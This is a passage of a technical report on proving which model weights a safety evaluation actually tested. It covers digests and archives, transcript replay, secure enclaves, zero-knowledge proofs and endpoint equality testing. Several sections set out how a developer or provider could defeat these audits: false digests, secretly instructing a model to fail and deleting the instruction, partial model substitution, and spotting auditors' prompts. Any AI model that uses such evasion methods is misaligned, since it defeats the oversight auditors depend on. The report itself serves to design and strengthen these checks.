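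The record should also include the version of the test software. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, which scored 63.7 on a general knowledge test with one testing program and 48.8 with another. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the 12 papers fully specified its test software, mainly because they referred to labels whose contents can change, whereas a digest of the software would have been permanent. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes another useful precaution, which is to include in each log the code revision and a flag showing whether the code had changes not yet saved as a new revision.

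The record below belongs to the invented example of checkpoints A and B from the first section. The digests are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test and result | 100 network-intrusion tasks, 40 attempts at each; 1,680 successes in 4,000 attempts (42 percent) |
| Tested version | Checkpoint A, root digest 3f9a…c207; 16-bit weights, no adapter |
| Release weights | Checkpoint B, root digest b81d…04e6; entry added March 8 |
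| Lineage from A to B | Reinforcement learning for shorter answers, 220 steps, March 5–8; training data d2c4…71b0; training code 77ac0f2 |
| Copy in service | 8-bit conversion of B, root digest 5e07…9a1c; conversion record 60bb…e3d8 |
| Test code | Revision 5d20e1b, no unsaved changes; task files a904…2f6e |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0 (how much chance affects the choice of each token); at most 200,000 tokens per attempt; random seeds in the log |
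| Prompt and tools | System prompt 18cf…b5a2; command line and Python; no internet |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals present; classifiers off |
| Transcripts | All 4,000, including crashed attempts, with the log probability of every token; digest c37e…680d |
| Date and responsible person | March 2–4, 2026; Maria Lindqvist, cyber evaluations lead (signed) |

The log probabilities show how much probability the model assigned to each token it produced. Someone who later reruns the archived checkpoint can compare the new values with the recorded ones token by token, which is a far more sensitive check than comparing overall scores.

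Checkpoint B did not exist when the test ran, so the developer adds its digest later as a new entry, without changing the original. The fields for the tested version and settings should be complete before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer could try several setups and then describe the most convenient one as the plan. *SteerCheck* (2026) describes a research project in which the team recorded digests in an append-only ledger before opening the corresponding outputs.

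### What to keep, and what it costs

A digest can confirm that a file is the right one, but it can't restore a lost file. Retraining can't be relied on to recreate lost weights exactly, since Liu and Tsai could not reproduce even a calibration file exactly, and training a large model involves far more arithmetic on far more machines. The developer therefore has to keep complete copies of the tested checkpoint, the helpful-only version and the raw transcripts. The developer must choose to do this, because training software often deletes old checkpoints automatically, as the K2 Team's did.

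Storing weights is cheap by the standards of AI development. At 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. The tested checkpoint, the helpful-only version and the release weights total 6 terabytes, and an 8-bit copy of the release adds about 1. Keeping all of these at two sites takes 14 terabytes. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, that costs $4,200 a year, less than Mahajan accidentally spent on one benchmark run. Keeping ten tested checkpoints at both sites would take 40 terabytes and cost $12,000 a year. These totals exclude the optimizer state, which training software saves so that it can resume a run. It is often several times larger than the weights, but repeating a test doesn't require it.

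Transcripts are smaller. If the 4,000 attempts in the example average 100,000 tokens, they contain 400 million tokens. Storing each token with its log probability takes about 8 bytes, or 3.2 gigabytes in total. Adding the 20 most likely alternatives at each position brings the total to about 67 gigabytes. Storing the probability of every possible token would take about 130 terabytes with a vocabulary the size of Gnani.AI's, which would be excessive.

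### What the records would settle

The records are most useful for catching mistakes. They also limit what a dishonest developer could get away with, though not completely.

| Dispute | Record that would help settle it | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer test the weights it released? | Both root digests and the archived files | Enter the digest of a checkpoint it never tested |
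| What training came after the test? | Lineage record | Omit a stage or describe its data misleadingly |
| Did a weak setup lower the score? | Settings, tools and test code | Enter settings it did not use |
| Did refusals or grading errors lower the score? | Raw transcripts | Run the test several times and keep one set |
| Did someone write the record afterwards? | Dated entry in an outside log | Log several records and show the auditor one |

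False digests are the most serious problem. The developer's own software writes the tested version's digest into the record, and nothing in the record proves that the weights it identifies produced the test transcripts. Someone has to rerun the archived checkpoint to establish that, unless secure hardware recorded which weights ran in the original test.

Lineage records have a similar weakness. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes whether anyone has altered the stored data from whether the developer performed the training honestly. Matching digests can answer the first question, but answering the second requires repeating some of the training. *OVIG* (2026) describes a way to limit how much must be repeated. The developer first commits to its evidence, then a random draw selects a few stretches of training for auditors to repeat. Because the developer can't predict the draw,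 it risks exposure wherever it cheats. However, the auditors need suitable hardware and the training data, which a company may be reluctant to provide.

An auditor with access to both sets of weights can also look for signs that they share an origin. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a score for this that requires only the weights and still works after common kinds of post-training. The score might reveal that a developer had archived an unrelated model. It would be less useful for detecting a missing training stage, because two checkpoints from the same run should look related whatever happened between them.

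Selective record-keeping is easier to discourage. If the developer has to log each test before it starts, the auditor can ask for all entries about the model and compare them with the developer's records of computer use. The developer would need to explain any large test that has no entry.

### The risk of theft

Every extra copy of the weights is another that someone could steal. This objection to keeping copies is strongest for the helpful-only version, which does not refuse harmful requests and which no public service needs. A company's security staff could reasonably want to delete that version as soon as testing ends.

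Encryption reduces the risk considerably. OpenAI already encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them, and it paused noncompliant internal work until that work met its new safeguards. An archive can have stricter controls because nobody uses it daily. The developer can keep the encrypted files offline and split the key into three parts, any two of which open the archive. The company's security team could hold one part, an outside auditor another, and an escrow agent the third. Recording a digest of the encrypted file would also let the custodian check for damage without being able to read the weights.

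If two parts of the key are lost, the archive can no longer be decrypted, so the holders should practise restoring a file from time to time. A retest also requires decrypting the weights and loading them onto working machines, where they are as exposed as in any other test.

Keeping one encrypted, offline copy of an ordinary tested checkpoint adds little risk when the release weights already sit on many servers. A helpful-only copy adds more, but the increase is limited because a thief with the release weights could train the refusals out of them. Deleting the helpful-only copy would also make some claims about the tests impossible to check. Anthropic called the version in its Mythos 5.1 biology trials "representative", and nobody could test that claim without the checkpoint. A sensible compromise is to keep the copy under the strictest custody for a fixed period, which depends partly on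 the law, and then destroy the key, making every encrypted copy unreadable at once.

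## Proving that a test ran on particular weights

The record for checkpoint A links a digest to 4,000 transcripts, but the developer's own software wrote both. An auditor can check whether A produced those transcripts by rerunning some of them on the archived weights. The developer can instead run the test inside secure hardware that signs the digest and the result together, or attach a cryptographic proof to the outputs.

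### Rerunning archived transcripts

The auditor recomputes the archived checkpoint's digest and then draws transcripts at random. The developer must have logged a digest of all the transcripts beforehand, so that it can't alter them after learning which the auditor picked. The auditor feeds each chosen transcript, prompt and answer together, into the model. A single pass gives the probability of every recorded token, which the auditor compares with the log probability in the record. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that models often process existing text three to five times faster than they write new text, so a rerun should take less computing time than the original test.

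Asking the model the same question again and comparing the answers would be a poor check, because rounding can make identical weights produce different text. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. A GPU's order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is processing. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one is more likely, and everything after that point may change. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers.

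When the auditor feeds in the recorded text, the model predicts each token from the same preceding text as before, so the answers don't diverge. Small differences in probability remain, so the auditor needs a tolerance. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary significantly between runs, while those near 0 or 1 vary much less. A single tolerance would be too strict for uncertain tokens or too loose for nearly certain ones. The auditor can set a separate limit for each group by replaying known genuine transcripts on several types of GPU.

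Even if the probabilities match perfectly, the model may not have produced the transcript from the recorded prompt, because a model assigns a probability to any text, including text it didn't write. A developer that wanted a low hacking score could secretly instruct the model to fail, delete the instruction from the transcripts, and record the probabilities that the model assigns to the failed attempts without it. An auditor who ran the same weights on the edited transcripts would get the same probabilities.

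Karvonen and colleagues use the random seed to close most of this gap. Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so an auditor with the same weights, settings and seed should nearly always get the same token. In their tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. For the rest, they calculate

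*δ* = (highest total on the auditor's machine) − (recorded token's total on the same machine).

The value *δ* is zero when the tokens match, small when two candidates nearly tied, and large when the recorded token had almost no chance of being chosen. The auditor averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs. If the model was following a hidden instruction, its transcript should contain more large values than honest runs do. The auditor should also supply the seeds, because a developer that chose its own could try many and keep the ones that happened to produce failures.

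Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. It distinguished 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because models with small faults still produced over 95 percent of the expected tokens. For the largest model, ordinary variation between two types of GPU hid a small change in temperature. One legitimate set-up, which used different software, differed from the rest about as much as the 8-bit memory did. These results are a good reason for the developer to record its hardware and software, and for the auditor to match them.

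The main experiments varied the number format or the sampling but kept the checkpoint fixed. A few hundred steps of training may alter a model's outputs less than 4-bit compression does, so the method might need many more tokens to distinguish A from neighbouring checkpoints. An evaluation usually produces plenty of tokens, about 400 million in the example of checkpoint A. If the developer has also archived the neighbouring checkpoints, the auditor can replay the same transcripts on each checkpoint and see which one fits them best.

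Deterministic software avoids most of these difficulties by fixing the order of addition regardless of what else the machine is doing. Two runs then match exactly if they use the same hardware and software. But the developer has to use such software in the original test, and the auditor needs the same type of GPU.

### How many transcripts to check

If 5 percent of the transcripts are false, an auditor needs to check 59 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. The chance that all 59 are genuine is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. This holds whether the test produced 4,000 transcripts or 4 million. If only 1 percent are false, the auditor needs to check 299.

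The number of checks an auditor needs depends on how large a deception would matter. Suppose checkpoint A succeeded in 47 percent of its 4,000 attempts, but the developer wanted to report 42 percent. The developer would have to replace 200 successes with false failures, or 5 percent of all transcripts. An auditor worried only about hidden successes can draw from the 2,320 recorded failures. False ones make up 8.6 percent of these, so 34 checks are enough. Hiding one percentage point takes 40 false transcripts, and finding one of those takes 173 checks. The auditor can therefore base the number of checks on how far the reported score is from the danger threshold.

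These figures assume that the auditor recognises every false transcript it draws. If it misses one in ten, the 59 checks become 66.

At an average of 100,000 tokens each, 59 transcripts contain 5.9 million tokens. Processing them would cost about $60 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, and processing all 4,000 transcripts would cost $4,000. Most auditors could therefore replay everything the model wrote and use sampling only for the slower parts of the check.

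Checking the tool outputs is likely to be the slowest part. In an intrusion task, much of the transcript consists of replies from the computers under attack, and a rerun of the model reuses those replies without checking them. If the developer had edited them, or had set up the target so that no attack could succeed, the model's tokens would still match. To detect this, the auditor has to rebuild the task environment and rerun the recorded commands. Somebody also has to regrade the attempts.

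A rerun requires decrypted weights on a working machine, and a developer will probably insist that the machine stays on its premises. The auditor then has to confirm that the machine loads the same file the auditor hashed. An auditor who controls the software can do this, but one who only sends requests to a machine the developer operates has little more assurance than an outside tester with API access.

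### Running the test in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about which code and data the enclave used. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that uses both features to test a model while keeping the weights secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer.

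1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs the image's digest together with the key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and confirm that the digest belongs to software they have reviewed.
3. The developer sends the weights and the auditor sends the test code and questions, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
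4. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the digests and runs the test.
5. The chip signs the digests together with the overall score, and the enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log.

The enclave computes the digest from the weights it is about to run, so nobody can attach the score to another checkpoint by mistake. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the system would also prevent accidental mix-ups, which may well be more common than fraud.

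The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits, on Amazon's enclaves, which have no GPU. It answered 500 prompts from each of three tests at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from using a CPU. Running on a CPU without the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as on the GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled that. At the prototype's speed, the 4,000 attempts of the intrusion test would take one machine almost seven years.

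GPUs with secure modes should be much cheaper to use. Schnabl and colleagues expected a total overhead of perhaps five times, though they did not measure it, and noted in 2025 that these modes did not yet work across several GPUs. The technology has since been used for larger models. Phala's *Meta* (2025), a cloud company's product page, lists Llama 3.3 70B as ready for use in a GPU enclave, with signed receipts, at $2 per million output tokens, compared with $58 for the prototype's 8-billion-weight model. Phala's product serves ordinary requests and doesn't run evaluations, but it uses the same kind of protected environment that an attested test would need. A 70-billion-weight model is still less than a fifth the size of the K2 flagship.

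Compression again raises the question of whether the tested model is equivalent to the original. The 4-bit model scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test in the enclave, while the 16-bit model scored 58.9 percent on the GPU. The enclave did not cause the gap, because the compressed model scored 52.6 and 48.6 percent on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues add a separate step in which an enclave compresses the weights and signs digests of the original and compressed versions. The signed digests prove where the compressed copy came from, but the developer still has to show that its score is a good guide to the original's.

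An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip or runs the enclave service. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave by observing side effects of a computation or by tampering with memory. Running the test on hardware from two makers makes a false result harder to produce, but the weights could then leak from either one.

In Anthropic's design for running models in secure hardware, a key server controls which environments may decrypt data, and therefore which ones are trusted. Anthropic is exploring designs in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers. An auditor would be a natural choice to run one for an evaluation.

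Secure hardware also can't fix a badly designed test. If the prompts are poor or the time limit is too short, the chip will sign a score that understates the model's capabilities. A developer could also run the test ten times and publish only one result, unless the auditor controls the questions or every session is logged before it starts. For agent tasks, the target computers and the grading program would also have to run in enclaves, or the auditor would have to check them separately.

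The prototype can sign each answer together with the prompt and the model's digest, which would be useful for trials with people. If the biologists who worked with Anthropic's "representative" version of Mythos 5.1 had received signed answers, the company could later have proved exactly which version they used. It would still have had to show that this version was representative.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

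A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim without revealing the secret information behind it. Here, the claim is that weights matching a published commitment produced a certain output from a certain prompt. The developer publishes the commitment first and, as with a digest, cannot later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to.

To create the proof, the developer's software rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers and encodes the intermediate values as polynomials. If a step in the calculation is wrong, two polynomials that should be equal are different. Two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points, so comparing them at one random point, chosen from a very large range, almost certainly exposes the error. The auditor can therefore check the proof with far less work than running the model,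 and without seeing the weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to whole evaluations in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their software proves that a model produced each of its answers to a test, then bundles the proofs, all tied to the same weights, into a certificate for the score. The developer can create the proofs after the model has answered, which suits an evaluation because nobody is waiting for a reply. However, the largest language model they tried had just 250,000 weights. Proving one inference, which produces one token, took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte file.

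Later systems are far faster. The largest model proved by November 2026 appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion weights, of which it uses about 16 billion for each token. It was the test case for FlashProve, the prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) compares FlashProve with Sable, a rival system from MoonMath.ai. The table shows how these and two other recent systems differ.

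| System | Largest model | Proving time | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 weights | 2,781 seconds | One token |
| *Seal, Then Sample*, September 2026 | 70 billion | 1,259 seconds | 5 of the 163 parts of one run |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds | The main operations in scoring a text |
| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | A full sequence of 4,096 tokens, without hiding the weights |
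| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400.7 billion | About 3.7 minutes for 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | By default, the next token after each passage |

FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. At that rate, proving the answers to 322 multiple-choice questions, each with a short prompt and a one-token answer, would take just under an hour. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the computation needed for ordinary use. That is too much for most everyday services but practical for a short test.

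Most dangerous-capability evaluations involve longer replies than these short tests. Current models often reason at length before they answer, and an agent's attempt at an intrusion task can run to 100,000 tokens. FlashProve's measurements cover passages of 1,024 tokens. It can also check every token of a stored reply, but it does so by a looser standard and does not check the random choice of tokens. A reply that has been cut short still passes, so a developer could conceal a successful attempt by removing its end.

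Sable covers the complete reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped, for sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. But Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights entirely. An auditor allowed to see the weights could use Sable, but could also rerun the transcripts instead.

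Both systems prove computations by a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic gives slightly different results from one machine to another. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. The effect on test scores may be small, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals in general knowledge and mathematics. Still, even a flawless proof may apply to a slightly different model from the one in service, and only comparing the two can show whether the difference matters.

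*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for audits. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This order prevents the developer from training the model on the test. The score must be simple to calculate, such as how much probability the model assigns to the correct answers, so the method suits question sets much better than tests in which the model writes a plan for grading or attacks a network.

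Proving only part of a computation saves time but gives weak protection. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 parts and committed to the values passed between them. They then proved the two end parts and three others drawn at random. If one of the remaining 161 parts is false, the chance of catching it is 3 in 161, or under 2 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. Sampling works much better for transcripts because a developer has to falsify many of them to change a score by several points, whereas a single false part can change the model's answer. The random draw also has to come from a source the developer doesn't control. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could try new commitments until the draw missed the false part, and each attempt takes only 12.5 milliseconds on a small model.

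All these systems depend on correct software as well as sound mathematics. Anthropic's collaborators proved FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but they tested the programs that carry it out rather than proving them correct. Lim and Yong used test parameters that would let whoever generated them forge proofs, so a real service would need parameters from a trusted source. They note that a commitment identifies a set of weights, not a product name. The developer must therefore show that the commitment was made from the archived checkpoint, whose ordinary digest will differ from the commitment.

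In September 2026, *Beyond Training* classed zero-knowledge proofs of inference as still requiring research, mainly because they take so much computation at frontier scale. FlashProve has since shown that they are feasible for a very large model, but they are not yet practical for long reasoning and agent tasks. For those, a rerun is the most useful method available now, preferably in secure hardware if the developer won't let the auditor control the machine.

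### Showing that the release descends from the tested version

If checkpoint A produced the test results and the developer released checkpoint B, the auditor may also want to confirm that B came from A by the steps in the lineage record. The most direct way is to repeat the training. The auditor loads a saved checkpoint, trains it for the declared number of steps with the recorded data, code and settings, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

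Repeating training is harder than repeating a test. It usually requires the optimizer state, which an archive meant only for repeating tests can leave out. Rounding differences also build up, because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Without deterministic software and matching hardware, the auditor has to accept a result that is close to the original but not identical, so a small deliberate change could go unnoticed. In reinforcement learning, the auditor can use the model's recorded attempts instead of generating new ones, and separately check that the model at that stage would have produced them.

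Repeating a few randomly chosen stretches of training gives limited assurance, as does checking random parts of a proof. Suppose the developer saved a checkpoint every 20 steps during the 220 steps between A and B, which gives 11 stretches, and hid extra training in one of them. An auditor who repeats three at random has a 27 percent chance of finding it. But the last stages of post-training are often short enough to repeat in full, which in this example would take about three days on hardware like the developer's.

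Cryptographic proofs of training are much further from practical use. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model. At that rate, proving 220 steps would take 55 hours even for this small model.

Comparing the weights takes less compute, and a score like the one in *Training Leaves Traces* might show that two models are unrelated. But B will resemble A whether B came from A or both came from the same earlier checkpoint, as a released model and a helpful-only version often do.

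An auditor without access to the weights can compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends many varied prompts to a suspected parent model and its suspected descendant, and measures how often their outputs agree. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test measures how often the suspected descendant agrees with models that are not its ancestors. If it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often, the auditor concludes that one model derives from the other. The auditor doesn't have to assume in advance how similar a parent and its descendant should be. Like a comparison of weights, however, the test would probably have trouble telling a parent from a sibling.

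None of these methods shows that A and B are equally capable. The K2 flagship gained 24 points on Terminal-Bench after the merge, and every step of that training was part of its published history. A complete replay would have confirmed that the release descended from the merged model, but the merged model's score would still have been a poor guide to the release's capability. Tests based on resemblance are even less informative about capability, because they are designed to recognise a descendant despite further training. The more retraining such a test can tolerate, the less a positive result reveals about how much the model has changed.

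Confirming the descent is still worthwhile, because an expert's judgement of the later training depends on an accurate record of it. If three days of training really consisted only of teaching the model to give shorter answers, a short retest of B may be enough. If the replay fails, the auditor no longer knows what training B received, and the developer should repeat the full evaluation on B.

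## Checking which model a public service runs

People who use a closed model over the internet have only an endpoint, a model name and the model's output. They don't have the weights or records that an auditor could ask for. To link the output to a system card, they must either trust the developer's promises about the name or test the endpoint from outside.

### What a developer promises with a name

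Anthropic makes the firmest promise. Its *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID refers to the same version for as long as the ID exists, and that an updated version gets a new ID. IDs from before the Claude 4.6 generation contain a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Newer IDs, such as claude-opus-5, have no date, but Anthropic says they are fixed too and calls it a common misconception that they move to the latest version.

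OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a reference page for customers, describes "snapshots" that "lock in a specific version of the model". The only snapshot it lists is gpt-6-astra, a name with no date in it. Google makes a weaker claim, that its stable models "usually don't change". All three companies also have, or have had, model names that they redirect to newer versions, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives the dates on which one of these names was redirected.

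| Name | Developer | What the name refers to |
|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-5 | Anthropic | One fixed version |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | Anthropic | The most recent dated version of Sonnet 4.5 |
| gpt-6-astra | OpenAI | A "snapshot", with no date |
| gpt-5.6 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family |
| chat-latest | OpenAI | A current ChatGPT model; introduced on May 28, 2026 and updated on June 24, August 6 and October 7 |
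| gemini-3.5-flash | Google | A stable model, which "usually" stays the same |
| Gemini "latest" names | Google | The newest release of that kind of model, with two weeks' notice of a change |

A test of chat-latest in September may therefore tell a customer little about chat-latest in November.

OpenAI's interface has also offered a response fingerprint, a short label called system_fingerprint. The forum thread *Seed param and reproducible output do not work* quotes OpenAI's definition of the label as representing the "backend configuration" the model runs with. A customer who sees a new label can tell that something has changed, but not whether it was the weights. OpenAI assigns the label itself, and a customer cannot check it against anything.

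None of these names comes with a published digest. Anthropic and OpenAI give none on the pages where they explain their model names, and Google defines its names by stage of release. Without a digest, outsiders have only the developer's word that a name refers to the tested checkpoint.

### One name, several models

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have what Anthropic calls "identical model weights" but different safeguards. For the previous pair, Anthropic also planned a third arrangement, in which selected biologists would use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. An auditor who confirmed the weights behind any of these services would still have to find out which safeguards applied.

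Claude Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5 when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions on average, but it expected most biology and chemistry requests to go to Opus 4.8. Someone who tested Fable 5 on virology through an ordinary account would therefore mostly have been testing the older model. Anthropic promised to inform users of each switch, though the outside testers mentioned in the first section found the switches recorded only in a separate log.

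A service offered as Fable 5.1 can run three different models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 took over after classifiers blocked cyber content, and Opus 5 took over after they blocked content on biology or AI research. Anthropic ran about 720 of its simulated conversations on the whole system, including the classifiers and substitute models. Switching models made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the substitute was less well aligned, but the substitute was also less able to give serious help with anything harmful.

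The result of a block also depends on how the customer reaches the model. Developers who use Anthropic's own interface can choose to retry a refused request on another Claude model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a blocked request to Fable 5 comes back marked as a refusal, which AWS advises customers to treat as a normal outcome. For an audit, a refusal is much better than an answer from another model because nobody can mistake it for Fable 5's answer.

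An auditor should also test each speed tier separately and record which one was used, because a service may run the model differently on each. OpenAI sells an "Ultrafast" tier that ran GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than the standard tier, and the company doesn't specify in its changelog whether the two use the same number format.

### Asking the model, and other simple tests

An obvious test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, putting 500 questions to each version of several open models. The models usually named their family and developer, but they gave a reliable answer about their size or number format less than 5 percent of the time. A system prompt telling non-LLaMA models that they were Meta's LLaMA also made many of them give the wrong name.

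Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise a model's style. In earlier work cited by Cai and colleagues, such a classifier was about 98 percent accurate at telling different models apart and about 80 percent accurate at telling a larger model from a smaller one in the same series. Cai and colleagues tried to use the same kind of classifier to tell four models from copies compressed to 8 bits, but its accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.7 percent, no better than chance.

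Benchmark scores are little better at distinguishing a model from an altered copy. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 8-bit copies of five models all scored within half a point of the originals. For Llama 3 70B, the gap was 0.33 points. If the two versions disagreed on 12 percent of questions, the median in Singh's comparisons, an auditor would need about 68,000 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that small, but MMLU has only about 14,000.

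A loss of a third of a point hardly matters for safety, but a general benchmark could also miss a few hours of extra training that made the model better at hacking without changing its general knowledge.

### Model Equality Testing

Statisticians have a better tool for this, the two-sample test, which compares two collections of data and asks whether both could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to language models. The auditor sends a set of prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the endpoint, several times each, and keeps all the answers. To compare two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

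distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer, and the reference model says yes half the time and no half the time. Two of its answers match with probability 0.5. If the endpoint says yes 80 percent of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.68, and an answer from each matches with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18. If the endpoint were also evenly split, the distance would be zero. Comparing answers only across the two groups would miss the change, because that match rate is 0.5 in both cases.

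Chance alone produces some distance between two limited sets of answers, even when both come from the same model. To allow for this, the auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If the original distance is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the models differ. An endpoint that serves the correct model will still fail this test about one time in 20.

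Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage of Wikipedia text. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. They tried the test on five open models with known changes, including compression to 8 and 4 bits and a hidden watermark in the text. The median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 percent. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a very small difference.

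The test also detected light fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate. After one pass through the data, or 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for safety audits because the auditor may not know what a developer trained the model on after capability testing.

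Commercial endpoints often return text without showing how it was split into tokens, so the test has to compare characters instead, which lowers its power. The character-based test still detected every swap between unrelated models, but it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75 percent of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. To limit false alarms, they accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, repeated each test ten times and failed an endpoint only if at least half the repeats found a difference. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock.

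A service can fail the test even if the company has not swapped the model. For one prompt about a book of interviews, all three of the Perplexity answers that the researchers print name St. Martin's Press and 1988, while the reference answers vary more. Different sampling settings could explain that as well as different weights could. A large distance also does not imply a large difference in ability. On programming tasks, differences in distance accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints. The test is good evidence of whether the weights and settings together match the reference, but it is poor evidence of whether the models are equally capable.

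### Getting past the test

A dishonest provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues tested this with 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20 percent of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution about 5 percent of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

An auditor can still detect partial substitution by collecting more answers. The distance shrinks with the square of the share of substituted answers, so substituting 20 percent leaves 4 percent of the original distance. The auditor then needs about 25 times as many samples, or 6,250 answers from each side instead of 250. At Gao and colleagues' prices, that would still cost less than $25. The provider saves a fifth of what it would save by substituting every answer.

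A provider can evade the check more effectively by recognising the auditor. If it spots a known benchmark question, or the same prompt arriving ten times, it can send those requests to the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. The auditor can respond by writing new prompts, using ordinary-looking accounts and spreading requests over several days.

Cai and colleagues also found the test much weaker on smaller models, where it had less than 20 percent power to detect compression even when every answer came from the compressed copy. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier median of 77.4 percent. The difference may be partly because Cai and colleagues estimated chance variation by shuffling, whereas Gao and colleagues drew fresh reference samples, which can give more power. They also warn of false alarms, because a reputable service can differ from the reference simply because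 of its serving software. An auditor should first try the test on a copy known to be genuine that runs on similar equipment.

Researchers have since applied tests of this kind to resellers of closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined eight model set-ups at three unofficial services that claimed to offer models such as GPT-5. At one service, the answers from "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed detectably from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test does not certify that a service runs the model it claims to, since the test covers only the sampled questions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models, including Claude and GPT, and estimates what share of a reseller's requests goes to a substitute.

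Outsiders checking a service that runs a closed model normally compare it with the developer's own endpoint. This works well for checking a reseller, but it cannot show whether the developer itself serves the version it tested.

### Ranks and log probabilities

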